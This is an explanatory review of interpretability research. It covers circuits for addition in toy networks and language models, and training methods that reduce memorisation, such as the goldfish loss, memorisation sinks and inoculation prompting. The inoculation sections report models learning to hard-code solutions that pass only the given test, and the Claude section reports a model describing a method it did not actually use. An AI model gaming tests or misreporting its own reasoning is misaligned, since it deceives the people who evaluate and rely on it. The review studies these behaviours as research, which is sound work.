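Researchers could follow the addition network from memorising to generalising only because they had worked out its circuit. If large models used the same circuits as small ones, researchers would not have to start that work again for every frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day). Addition is the best test case because researchers have studied how tiny networks, open language models and one commercial model do it. Parts of the toy circuit reappear in the larger models, but nobody has a full description of how those models add, and researchers disagree about the right description even for the tiny networks.

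### Clock and Pizza

Nanda and colleagues found a circuit that researchers now call the *Clock* because it adds two angles, much as moving a clock hand three hours forward from ten brings it to one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method.

That method, the *Pizza*, averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies inside the circle, towards 2. The midpoint of 0 and 4 is also towards 2 but nearer the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 is on the opposite side, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which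 ordinary neurons can easily compute, whereas the Clock has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible.

The score that the Pizza gives to a candidate answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the dial, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but the first factor can still fall to about 0.03. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when it was limited to one of its circles. With all six it got every sum right, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

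When the researchers isolated one circle in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores. The Clock formula still accounted for 75%, so a wrong formula can fit a network quite well if it shares a factor with the right one.

The method a network used depended on its width and on how much the researchers let it use attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods, and many used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, so how common circles appear to be may depend on which networks researchers choose to examine.

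Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different circuits. They downloaded trained networks of both kinds from Zhong and colleagues' collection and examined groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both kinds, two directions explained over 99% of the variation in the input to these neurons, and the points plotted along those directions formed the filled disc expected of the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The two networks' outputs do differ, however, because the right answer's score depends more on the distance between a and b in the Pizza network. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean less dependence, and found 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

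Whether toy networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a description that fits them all. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set, much as five frequencies together singled out the answer to 100 + 20 modulo 113. By this account, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The description covers more networks than the Clock does because it does not specify how each network computes its waves.

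### Shuffling five cards

A related task led to a dispute about a single kind of network. The network is given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards and has to name the one rearrangement that gives the same result as doing the first and then the second. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Two families of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only that part of the output reduced the loss by 70%.

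Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They found neurons that each test one fact, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. If the first shuffle moves that card to place 2, the second has to move the card in place 2 to place 1. The neuron adds one number for the place where the first shuffle puts the card and another for the place from which the second shuffle takes a card to fill place 1. For places 1 to 5, the first number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the second is the same with its sign reversed, so the two add up to zero exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any shuffle.

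The two accounts predict much the same scores. For the main family of matrices, a candidate's score in the comparison is the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. Counting the facts that a candidate shares with the right answer ranks the candidates in the same order, so a good fit to the outputs can't show which account is correct.

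Stander and colleagues therefore removed every neuron that did not fit their account, and 126 of 128 networks lost no accuracy. They also replaced the neurons' usual response, which turns negative sums into zero, with the absolute value, and the loss fell. One would expect this if the networks rely on whether a sum is zero, but the matrix account gives no reason for the change to help.

These intervention results are not conclusive, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got results in the same direction. They argue that both earlier accounts found real properties of single neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. Their own account combines the two and adds that the matrices only rearrange a small set of learned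 vectors.

They also set a harder test. If an explanation is right, a program should be able to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than by trying every input. With the coset explanation, the proven minimum was 0% for all 100 networks they trained. With their own, it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and the proof took about a third as long as trying every input, but for most of the rest the minimum was 0%. A minimum of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, since the proof may be too cautious, but in many of the cases where their own explanation failed, they found specific ways in which the network departed from it.

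The three teams reached three different explanations, even though they had advantages that nobody has with a language model. Stander and colleagues list some of these, including a small network, a task that mathematicians understand completely, and access to every possible input, here only 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

### Addition in language models

Ordinary addition differs from the toy task because sums do not wrap around to zero. A model must get both the size of the answer and its last digit right.

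In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2-XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, computes the approximate size of a sum separately from details such as whether it is odd or even. They fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then read the activity in its intermediate layers as if it were the final output. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

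For 15 + 93, some layers gave high scores to all the numbers near 108. Others gave high scores to every even number, or every number ending in 8. If the rough estimate leaves the numbers from 100 to 115, and other layers favour those ending in 8, only 108 remains. These scores are made up of slow and fast waves, which the researchers call *Fourier features*, after the mathematical method for splitting a signal into waves. Attention mostly supplied the fast waves, and the MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, mostly supplied the slow ones. Removing slow waves from attention, or fast waves from the MLPs, did no harm.

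The waves came from pretraining. When the researchers trained the same network on sums starting from random weights, it showed no waves and was less accurate. But it reached perfect test accuracy when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a more precise shape to the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They describe each number a by nine quantities, namely a itself and

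cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one period, the points would form a helix, which goes round a circle as it rises. The number 27 is seven tenths of the way round the circle with period 10, and 36 is six tenths. Together they make thirteen tenths, or one full turn plus three tenths, which is the position of any number ending in 3. The other periods and the straight line distinguish 63 from 53 or 73.

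To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with activity from a different sum. Swapping the full activity raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Swapping only the nine fitted quantities raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a fit using curves without waves raised it by only 3.09. The shape worked less well on other tasks. It had 66% of the full effect for multiplying by 1.5, and did no better than the curves without waves for dividing by 5 and rounding down.

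Kantamneni and Tegmark then found a helix for the answer at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its output. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to that token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 form the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They call this the Clock algorithm. The helix for the sum shows that the model has computed the answer, but not whether it used the Clock or the Pizza, which differ in how they compute it. GPT-J also got about a fifth of the 10,000 sums wrong, and the swaps used only sums it could solve.

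Looking at single neurons gives a less orderly account. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) identified the parts of several open models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, that matter most for arithmetic. Each important neuron seemed to follow a narrow rule of thumb, such as responding when one number or the result falls within some range. No single rule gives the answer, but many together favour the right one, and the researchers conclude that this "bag of heuristics" accounts for most of the models' accuracy. Their labels for the neurons are approximate. For example, they classified one neuron as responding to results between 4 and 6 or to the pattern 005. The three number tokens it promotes most are 5, 005 and 05, which fit the label, but the next seven, such as 948 and 891, have little to do with it.

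The helix and the heuristics could coexist, because a wave with period 10 could drive a neuron that responds to results ending in 5. The accounts differ on whether one procedure organises all these neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests more organisation than a bag of heuristics, because it reports separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units in many models, even where a whole number is a single token. It also acknowledges that researchers have no unified account of basic arithmetic in language models.

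### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, does addition. They built a substitute model that replaces the MLPs with millions of *features*, patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influence one another and the answer.

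For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel paths. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, where a feature for "6 plus 9" led to an answer ending in 5. Together they gave 95. This resembles the division of labour in GPT-2-XL, although the researchers used a different method and a model from a different company.

When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add the units, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the graph matched that procedure. The model probably learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but learned to do them by predicting text. So a model's own account is poor evidence about whether it recalled an answer or worked it out.

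The path for the last digit also complicates the distinction between memorising and generalising. The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a table. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so a model can easily memorise them all. It can then combine these memorised facts with a rough estimate of the answer's size to solve sums it has never encountered, which is a form of generalisation. This may partly explain why arithmetic suffered when Merullo and colleagues deleted the rarely used directions in OLMo-2's weights.

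| Study | Models | Main test | How much the account explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned on addition | Filtering waves out of layers | Waves that the account treats as unnecessary can go without loss; five waves suffice for 15 + 93 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Swapping fitted activity between sums | 86% of the effect of a full swap in GPT-J, on sums it solves |
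| Nikankin and colleagues | Several open models | Classifying neurons and switching them off | Most of the accuracy on simple arithmetic |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tracing single prompts through a substitute model | Individual sums, with no figure for addition as a whole |

### What carried over

The clearest match between toy networks and language models is that both use waves. The toy circuit gave researchers a reason to look for circles in language models, and they found them. Like the toy circuit, language models also combine several periods, each of which leaves some answers indistinguishable on its own.

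The specific frequencies did not carry over. The toy network's frequencies were arbitrary and changed from run to run, whereas the language models use periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had expected this kind of difference. They distinguish *strong universality*, in which similarly trained networks end up with the same circuits, from *weak universality*, in which they share principles but differ in the details. They found support only for the weak form in their own networks, and the studies of addition fit it too.

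The account of how the toy circuit develops has not carried over either. Nikankin and colleagues also checked earlier points in training and found that the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early on. This is hard to reconcile with a long period of pure memorising followed by a late change to the Clock.

None of this work studies today's frontier models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small commercial model in 2024, and more capable models have since replaced it. Recent work on arithmetic circuits often goes back to toy models. *Assign and Add* (2026), for example, shows that a small transformer uses the same circuit for modular addition whether a problem gives the numbers directly or through variables.

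### Why larger models are harder

The progress measures for the addition network depended on knowing its circuit, and nobody can write down the algorithm for summarising a contract or judging whether a joke works. Addition is one of the few skills for which researchers could try something similar in a language model. They could fit the helix to a finished Pythia model and then measure how much of the helix's effect was present at each earlier checkpoint, but they could do this only after training had ended.

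Features in a language model also share neurons, which is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature is a direction in the plane and the directions are 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two. The network can remove this interference by setting negative readings to zero. If two features are present at once, each with a strength of 1, the reading for each is only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together, but a single neuron's activity reflects a mixture of features.

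Researchers try to separate the features mixed together in a model's activity by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild that activity from a few entries in a very large dictionary of features. The rebuilt version loses some information, so an explanation based on the dictionary can miss part of what the model does. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the rebuilt activity replaced the original, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

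Every part of the addition network served addition, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many skills. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in texts that contained no written sum, such as when the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. A study of prompts like "36 + 59 =" would not reveal this use. The studies of open models also used only numbers small enough to fit into one token, and even a good explanation of how models add those may not apply to longer numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tested four open models on sums with one to six digits and found accuracies from 61% to 97%. It then studied the most accurate model, which is reasonable because a model has to be able to add before anyone can explain how it does so, but this leaves the failures unexplained.

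Removing a part of a larger model is a less reliable test of how much that part matters, because other parts can compensate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early open model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers switched them off, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads began to copy it. In the addition network, by contrast, nothing fully made up for a deleted frequency.

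Outside researchers can't follow a circuit through training in the most capable commercial models, because the companies don't publish the weights, let alone a full series of checkpoints. They have to use open models such as Pythia and OLMo instead. Anthropic's staff found the paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, but they studied the finished model, so their findings can't show whether the path that makes a rough estimate or the one that uses a table of digits formed first.

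The analysis also takes a lot of work. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only a few dozen words. A frontier model may work through thousands of tokens on one problem. The same article notes that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

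### Is toy work worth doing?

Toy networks are useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. The Clock led to the helix, and the small models of superposition led researchers to build feature dictionaries. Researchers can also test methods on toy networks, because they can check the resulting explanation against a task they fully understand. Although the card-shuffling dispute complicated the picture, it exposed weaknesses in interventions that researchers also use on large models.

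The objection is that toy tasks were chosen because they have neat solutions. A method that works on a network with one skill and a known formula may reveal little about a model with many skills and no known formula, and understanding another toy network more completely won't solve that problem. Nanda, who led the work on the addition circuit, has since moved away from complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind now starts from a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method that might help and measures progress on a related task. Earlier that year, the team reported that simple probes, which use one direction in a model's activity, detected harmful intent in prompts better than sparse autoencoders did.

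This approach lowers the standard of success. To detect memorisation, a developer would need only a signal that reliably separates recalled answers from computed ones on problems where the truth is known, without having to find the circuit for addition. However, the signal could fail on a new kind of problem without anyone knowing why, which a full explanation should prevent.

Others still aim for the full explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field is making progress towards it. He cited language models he and his colleagues had trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections and the circuits are much simpler. This approach avoids some of the complexity of an ordinary model by training a different kind of model. The researchers had not managed to keep such models interpretable beyond tens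 of millions of non-zero weights, which is far below frontier size.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), is more cautious about every current method. It divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposal, and identifies unsolved problems at each stage. Its authors include people who worked on toy networks and people who worked on Claude, so the doubts are not just one group's criticism of the other.

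Automation could remove much of the labour. Chughtai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if universality proved false, researchers should shift to scalable, more automated methods that work directly on the models of interest. That year, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2-XL and then predict each neuron's activity from its explanation. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Models have improved greatly since then, and can also look for circuits instead of labelling single neurons.

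More capable models would speed up the search for explanations, but they would also make it easier to produce wrong ones in large numbers. Wrong explanations can look well supported, as when the Clock formula fitted three-quarters of a Pizza network's behaviour and the coset account passed a series of careful interventions. Automated analysis therefore needs a stricter test than a good fit. The proofs by Wu and colleagues are one candidate, but they worked for only about half of the networks. That was on a task with 14,400 possible inputs, and no one can list every possible input to a language model.

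## Can training tell a model what to memorise and what to learn as a rule?

A developer doesn't need to understand a model's circuits to influence whether it memorises. The simplest methods are to change the training data or penalise large weights. More targeted methods change which tokens of a passage count towards the loss, which neurons a repeated passage can train, or the instructions in the training prompts. These can sharply reduce recitation or stop a shortcut from becoming the model's default behaviour, but much of what the model learned can often still be drawn out in other ways.

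### Duplicates, variety and weight decay

Models usually memorise a text verbatim only after seeing it many times, so removing duplicates from the training data is an obvious first step to reduce memorisation. Hans, Wen and colleagues cite Kandpal and colleagues' finding that this works in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), but add that web data contain many near-copies, such as one news article under several headlines, which are hard to find at scale.

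Removing duplicates can also reduce a model's general ability. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on web text mixed with a few simple children's stories. Models trained repeatedly on the stories predicted new stories better than models trained on each story once. The repetition had taught them something general about such stories as well as the stories themselves.

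Adding varied examples to the training data can make a model more likely to learn a rule than to memorise answers. It did so in the two-hop experiments and when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models with varied prompts and worked reasoning. But the examples have to cover the right cases, because the two-hop network never learned to chain facts that had appeared only on their own.

Weight decay encourages small networks to learn a rule, but it is much less effective at preventing recitation in language models. Hans and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 which found that weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) were not enough to prevent memorisation. In their own experiments, ordinary training with a weight decay of 0.1 still produced exact recitation. One likely reason is that a model cannot work out an address or the exact wording of an article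 from a rule.

### Facts and sums in small transformers

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, asked whether a model's size determines whether it memorises or generalises. They trained small character-level transformers on two datasets. One had all the sums and differences of two numbers from 0 to 9 except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The other had 50 sentences naming capital cities, which a model could only memorise. They trained each size of model on the datasets separately and then together, and tested it ten times on each of the four missing problems.

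| Parameters | Missing problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, facts only | Missing problems, both datasets | Capitals, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500–2,100 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,300–6,600 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 20,000–23,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that a model too small to memorise has to find the rule, that larger models memorise instead, and that adding facts to the training data suppresses the rule at every size. The pattern stayed the same when they gave all the models a weight decay of 0.1. The largest model still got none of the missing problems right after 1.5 million steps of training on arithmetic, so it did not grok.

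These striking results come from 40 attempts at only four problems, all with the same two digits. The scores are also the best of about 120 tests in each run. The smallest model's rule was narrow. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got every addition wrong and only 4.75% of subtractions right.

A lack of room to memorise the answers may not explain the model's success either. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, the model could store about 1,150 bits, more than the roughly 830 needed for all 196 training answers. That rate may not hold for such a tiny model, though.

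The joint runs don't isolate the effect of the facts, because Barron and White also changed the context length and the batch size. The smallest model then got only 31% of additions right, so it had failed to learn even the training sums. The two-hop network stored 40,000 facts and also learned a rule for combining them, which shows that memorising and learning a rule don't always conflict. The larger models had only 196 problems to learn, so memorising them may have been easier than learning a rule. A test with a bigger table of sums could show whether model size or the amount of data made the difference.

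### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans and colleagues developed the *goldfish loss* to stop a model from learning any passage in full. The model reads the whole text as usual, but the training program leaves some tokens out when it computes the loss:

goldfish loss = −(1 ÷ number of counted tokens) × sum over counted tokens of log p(token, given all earlier tokens).

Suppose a text says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, and the program leaves "1932" out of the words this sentence trains the model to predict. The year is still part of the input when the model learns to predict "after". But if the model later recites the sentence, it has to guess the year. If the guess is wrong, the recitation no longer matches the original text, and the rest usually fails too.

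The program has to leave out the same tokens in every copy. If it chose one token in four at random each time, the chance of leaving out a given token in all of five copies would be less than one in a thousand, so the model would soon learn the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore let the preceding text decide:

1. For each token, the program takes the 13 tokens before it.
2. A hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input, turns them into a number between 0 and 1.
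3. If the number is below 1/k, the program leaves the token out of the loss. With k = 4, this removes about a quarter of all tokens.

A copy of an article under a different headline has the same gaps, except in the first few tokens. If only the seven preceding tokens determine each gap, a model might never learn to finish a common name such as "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

Hans and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why the gaps matter. If a model gives each token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999, it has a 77% chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly. If every third token is a gap that the model fills correctly 95% of the time, that chance falls to 1%. For 16 tokens, the chance falls only from 98% to 75%, so short secrets may get little protection. With k = 4, a phone number that takes up four tokens has about a 32% chance of containing no gap.

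In their hardest test, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model reproduced 84 of them word for word after ordinary training, and none after training with the goldfish loss at k = 4. They also trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times. With k = 3 or 4, its continuations overlapped with the original passages about as much as those of a model never trained on them. With k = 4, the model's first error fell on a left-out token in 81% of cases, which supports the explanation.

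The researchers found no systematic loss of general ability on standard tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding Wikipedia to the training data helped the goldfish models as much as the ordinary one. The goldfish models learned more slowly because fewer tokens counted towards the loss. To match ordinary training on 20 billion tokens, a model with k = 4 must train on 26.7 billion.

Later work applied the method to larger models and measured overlap with Rouge-L, a score based on the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, where 1 means a perfect copy. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) left only 2% of tokens out of the loss. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most test passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The goldfish models did as well or better on standard tests. *Apertus* (2025)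 describes the same approach in the pretraining of two open language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both scored about 0.18 on books inserted into the training data, the same as on unrelated books, however often the inserted books had appeared.

The goldfish loss can't remove what a model has already memorised. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used it to continue training models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models recited the training text about as often as text outside this training, but recitation rose slightly in the largest model. The paper suggests that this model had already learned the tokens that the loss leaves out from Wikipedia during pretraining.

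The method also reduces some kinds of memorisation more than others. Most tokens still count towards the loss, so the model stores much of each passage, and someone with a candidate text can often tell that the model trained on it. A test based on loss alone identified over 95% of the training texts for the ordinary model and under 10% for the goldfish models with k = 3 or 4, at a setting that wrongly flags one new text in 1,000. When Hans and colleagues adjusted the loss for how easily each text compresses, the test still identified more than 60%. A search over 30 candidate continuations at a time also recovered more text from models with fewer gaps, although it had little success with the k = 3 model. None of these tests checks whether the model learned a rule instead of the text.

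### Neurons set aside for repeated text

Ghosal and colleagues let a model memorise, but try to confine the memories to neurons that a developer can later remove. Their first experiments showed why such neurons are hard to find after ordinary training. In one run they repeated 100 stories 128 times each, and in another they added random strings to the stories instead. Removing the neurons linked to the random strings did little harm, but removing those linked to the ordinary stories damaged the model's general command of language much more. Merullo and colleagues' edit of OLMo-2 similarly damaged arithmetic along with recitation.

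One remedy, training a group of "memory" neurons only on repeated passages and the remaining "general" neurons only on other text, failed for two reasons. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages, so the model predicted new text less well. They also came to depend on the memory neurons, which were active throughout training, so removing the memory neurons made the model even worse.

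*Memorization sinks* avoid both problems by letting every passage train the general neurons. The method works on the neurons in the model's MLPs:

1. The developer reserves some neurons in each MLP as a pool of sinks. In the main experiment, 70% of the neurons were shared by all text and 30% were in the pool.
2. Every document gets an identifier, and all copies of a document get the same one.
3. The identifier determines which sinks are active. In the main experiment, this was 30% of the pool, while the rest stayed switched off.
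4. The program trains the shared neurons and the active sinks on the document as usual.
5. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

In an MLP with 1,000 neurons, for example, 700 would be shared and 300 would be sinks. Each document would activate 90 of the sinks, and two unrelated documents would have about 27 of those in common.

The method relies on the fact that many documents reinforce a general pattern, such as how dialogue is punctuated, while only copies of a story reinforce its exact wording. Between copies, training on other documents partly erases the memory of that wording. In an ordinary model, this cycle of learning and forgetting spreads the memory across all the neurons. A story's sinks are switched off for most other documents, so they keep more of the memory. The loss on the next copy is then already low, so training does little to store the wording in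 the shared neurons.

Removing the sinks from a small model trained on the stories raised its loss on repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as one trained normally on the same data. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between loss on repeated stories and loss on new ones, again with little or no harm to prediction of new text.

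A substantial part of the memory may therefore remain in the shared neurons. The researchers measured loss rather than whether the model could recite the stories, and they leave determined attempts to extract the stories to future work. They also measured general ability by loss, on new text, so it is unclear how the method affects reasoning or factual knowledge in a large model.

The main practical difficulty is assigning the right identifiers. The method still worked when 10% of the copies of repeated documents got a wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%, so a developer must first find most of the duplicates. Unlike deduplication, the method lets the model keep what it learns from repetition that helps it with new text.

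### Asking for the shortcut

*Inoculation prompting* works by changing the wording of the training prompts. Its closest case to memorising is code that passes only the test it was given. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the test checks that the list 3, 8, 5 gives 8. A hard-coded solution returns 8 for any list. A model trained on many such solutions learns to write them for new problems too.

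Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, kept the bad solutions but added a request for them to every training prompt. In one version, they asked for code that would work only on the given test and fail on other inputs. They then removed the request and tested the model on new problems, using two hidden tests as well as the visible one.

After fine-tuning with the requests, Qwen-2-7B, an open model without instruction training, wrote more correct solutions and fewer hard-coded ones than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. With two of the four requests, it did better than before fine-tuning, although every training solution was hard-coded. The researchers suggest that it still learned from these examples to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use the language C#, worked much less well.

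*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) gives exact rates for larger models on the same kind of task. The figures are for *stratified inoculation*, a variant introduced in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026). This variant adds some clean examples, here correct solutions, under ordinary prompts that don't ask for hard-coding. All the figures in the table except those in the last column are rates of hard-coding on new problems.

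| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, no request | Stratified inoculation, no request | Stratified inoculation, request restored | Before fine-tuning, with request | Correct code after stratified inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% | 67.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% | 60.3% |

The clean examples probably account for some of the drop from over 87% to about 5%, because they directly show the model what to do when the request is absent.

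Most tests of inoculation prompting concern unwanted traits, such as flattery, insults or harmful advice, rather than memorisation. Even hard-coding only partly resembles memorisation, because the program that returns 8 has a stored answer but the model that writes such programs for new problems has learned a general habit. Another test by Wichers and colleagues comes closer to the choice between a shortcut and a rule. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings, and the test data reversed this link. Telling the model about the link during training recovered most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost.

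None of these studies marked repeated passages with a request to memorise them and then measured how much the model recited when the request was left out. The 2,000 Wikipedia passages from the goldfish experiment would suit such a test.

### Why the request may help

Training changes a model more when the model gives the target token a low probability. Suppose a model gives the first token of a hard-coded solution a probability of 2% under a normal prompt and 60% when the prompt asks for hard-coding. The loss on that token falls from 3.9 to 0.5. The size of the gradient on the token's score, which is 1 minus its probability, falls from 0.98 to 0.40.

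Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, propose that inoculation works because a request that makes the bad behaviour less surprising reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour under all prompts. They tested this by teaching a model that a persona called Alice writes in capitals. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

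Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula:

change in default behaviour ≈ k × (rate in the training data − rate that the request already produces).

Here k is the share of the change under the training prompt that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model hard-codes 5% of its solutions by default and 70% on request, and all the training solutions are hard-coded. Training can then raise the rate on request by only 30 points. If k is 1, the default rate rises by the same amount, to 35%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to 100%. A request that produces more of the behaviour before training should therefore protect better. In four of the five cases the researchers tested, the correlation between how much of the behaviour a request produced before training and how well it protected was between 0.57 and 0.90.

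In the fifth case, Qwen-2-7B on the coding problems, none of the requests made the model hard-code before fine-tuning, yet they still worked. Lower surprise at the start of training can't explain that result. The model may have learned during training to hard-code only when the request was present.

The formula also predicts side effects. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, while asking it to be playful. The model didn't become more playful by default, but it didn't learn the empathy either, because the request had already made its answers more empathetic. When the answers were playful and brief and the request was to be brief, the model learned to be playful without becoming brief.

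Part of the benefit may come from using any fixed prompt in training, because the model ties what it learns to that context. Africa and Holmes attribute this finding to Riché and Warncke (2026). The wording still matters in some cases. Tan and colleagues wrote a harmless prompt that closely resembled a successful one, but it did not protect against the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on insecure code.

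### How the behaviour comes back

As the table shows, a user can bring back most of the hard-coding by typing the training request or something close to it. Qwen and OLMo hard-code far more often under that request than they did before fine-tuning, so training strengthened this behaviour. Gemma already hard-coded 96.9% of its solutions on request before fine-tuning, so we can infer little about the effect of training from its rate of 80.1% afterwards.

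The behaviour may return even when a user doesn't ask for it. According to Africa and Holmes, Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt similar in form to the training prompt can bring it back even when it means the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses a special token as the warning label, reports that negated versions of the training prompt often have the same effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in two sizes of Qwen2.5, the prompts that brought back more of the behaviour also produced internal activity closer to that under the training prompt. This similarity in activity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did, though the evidence is correlational.

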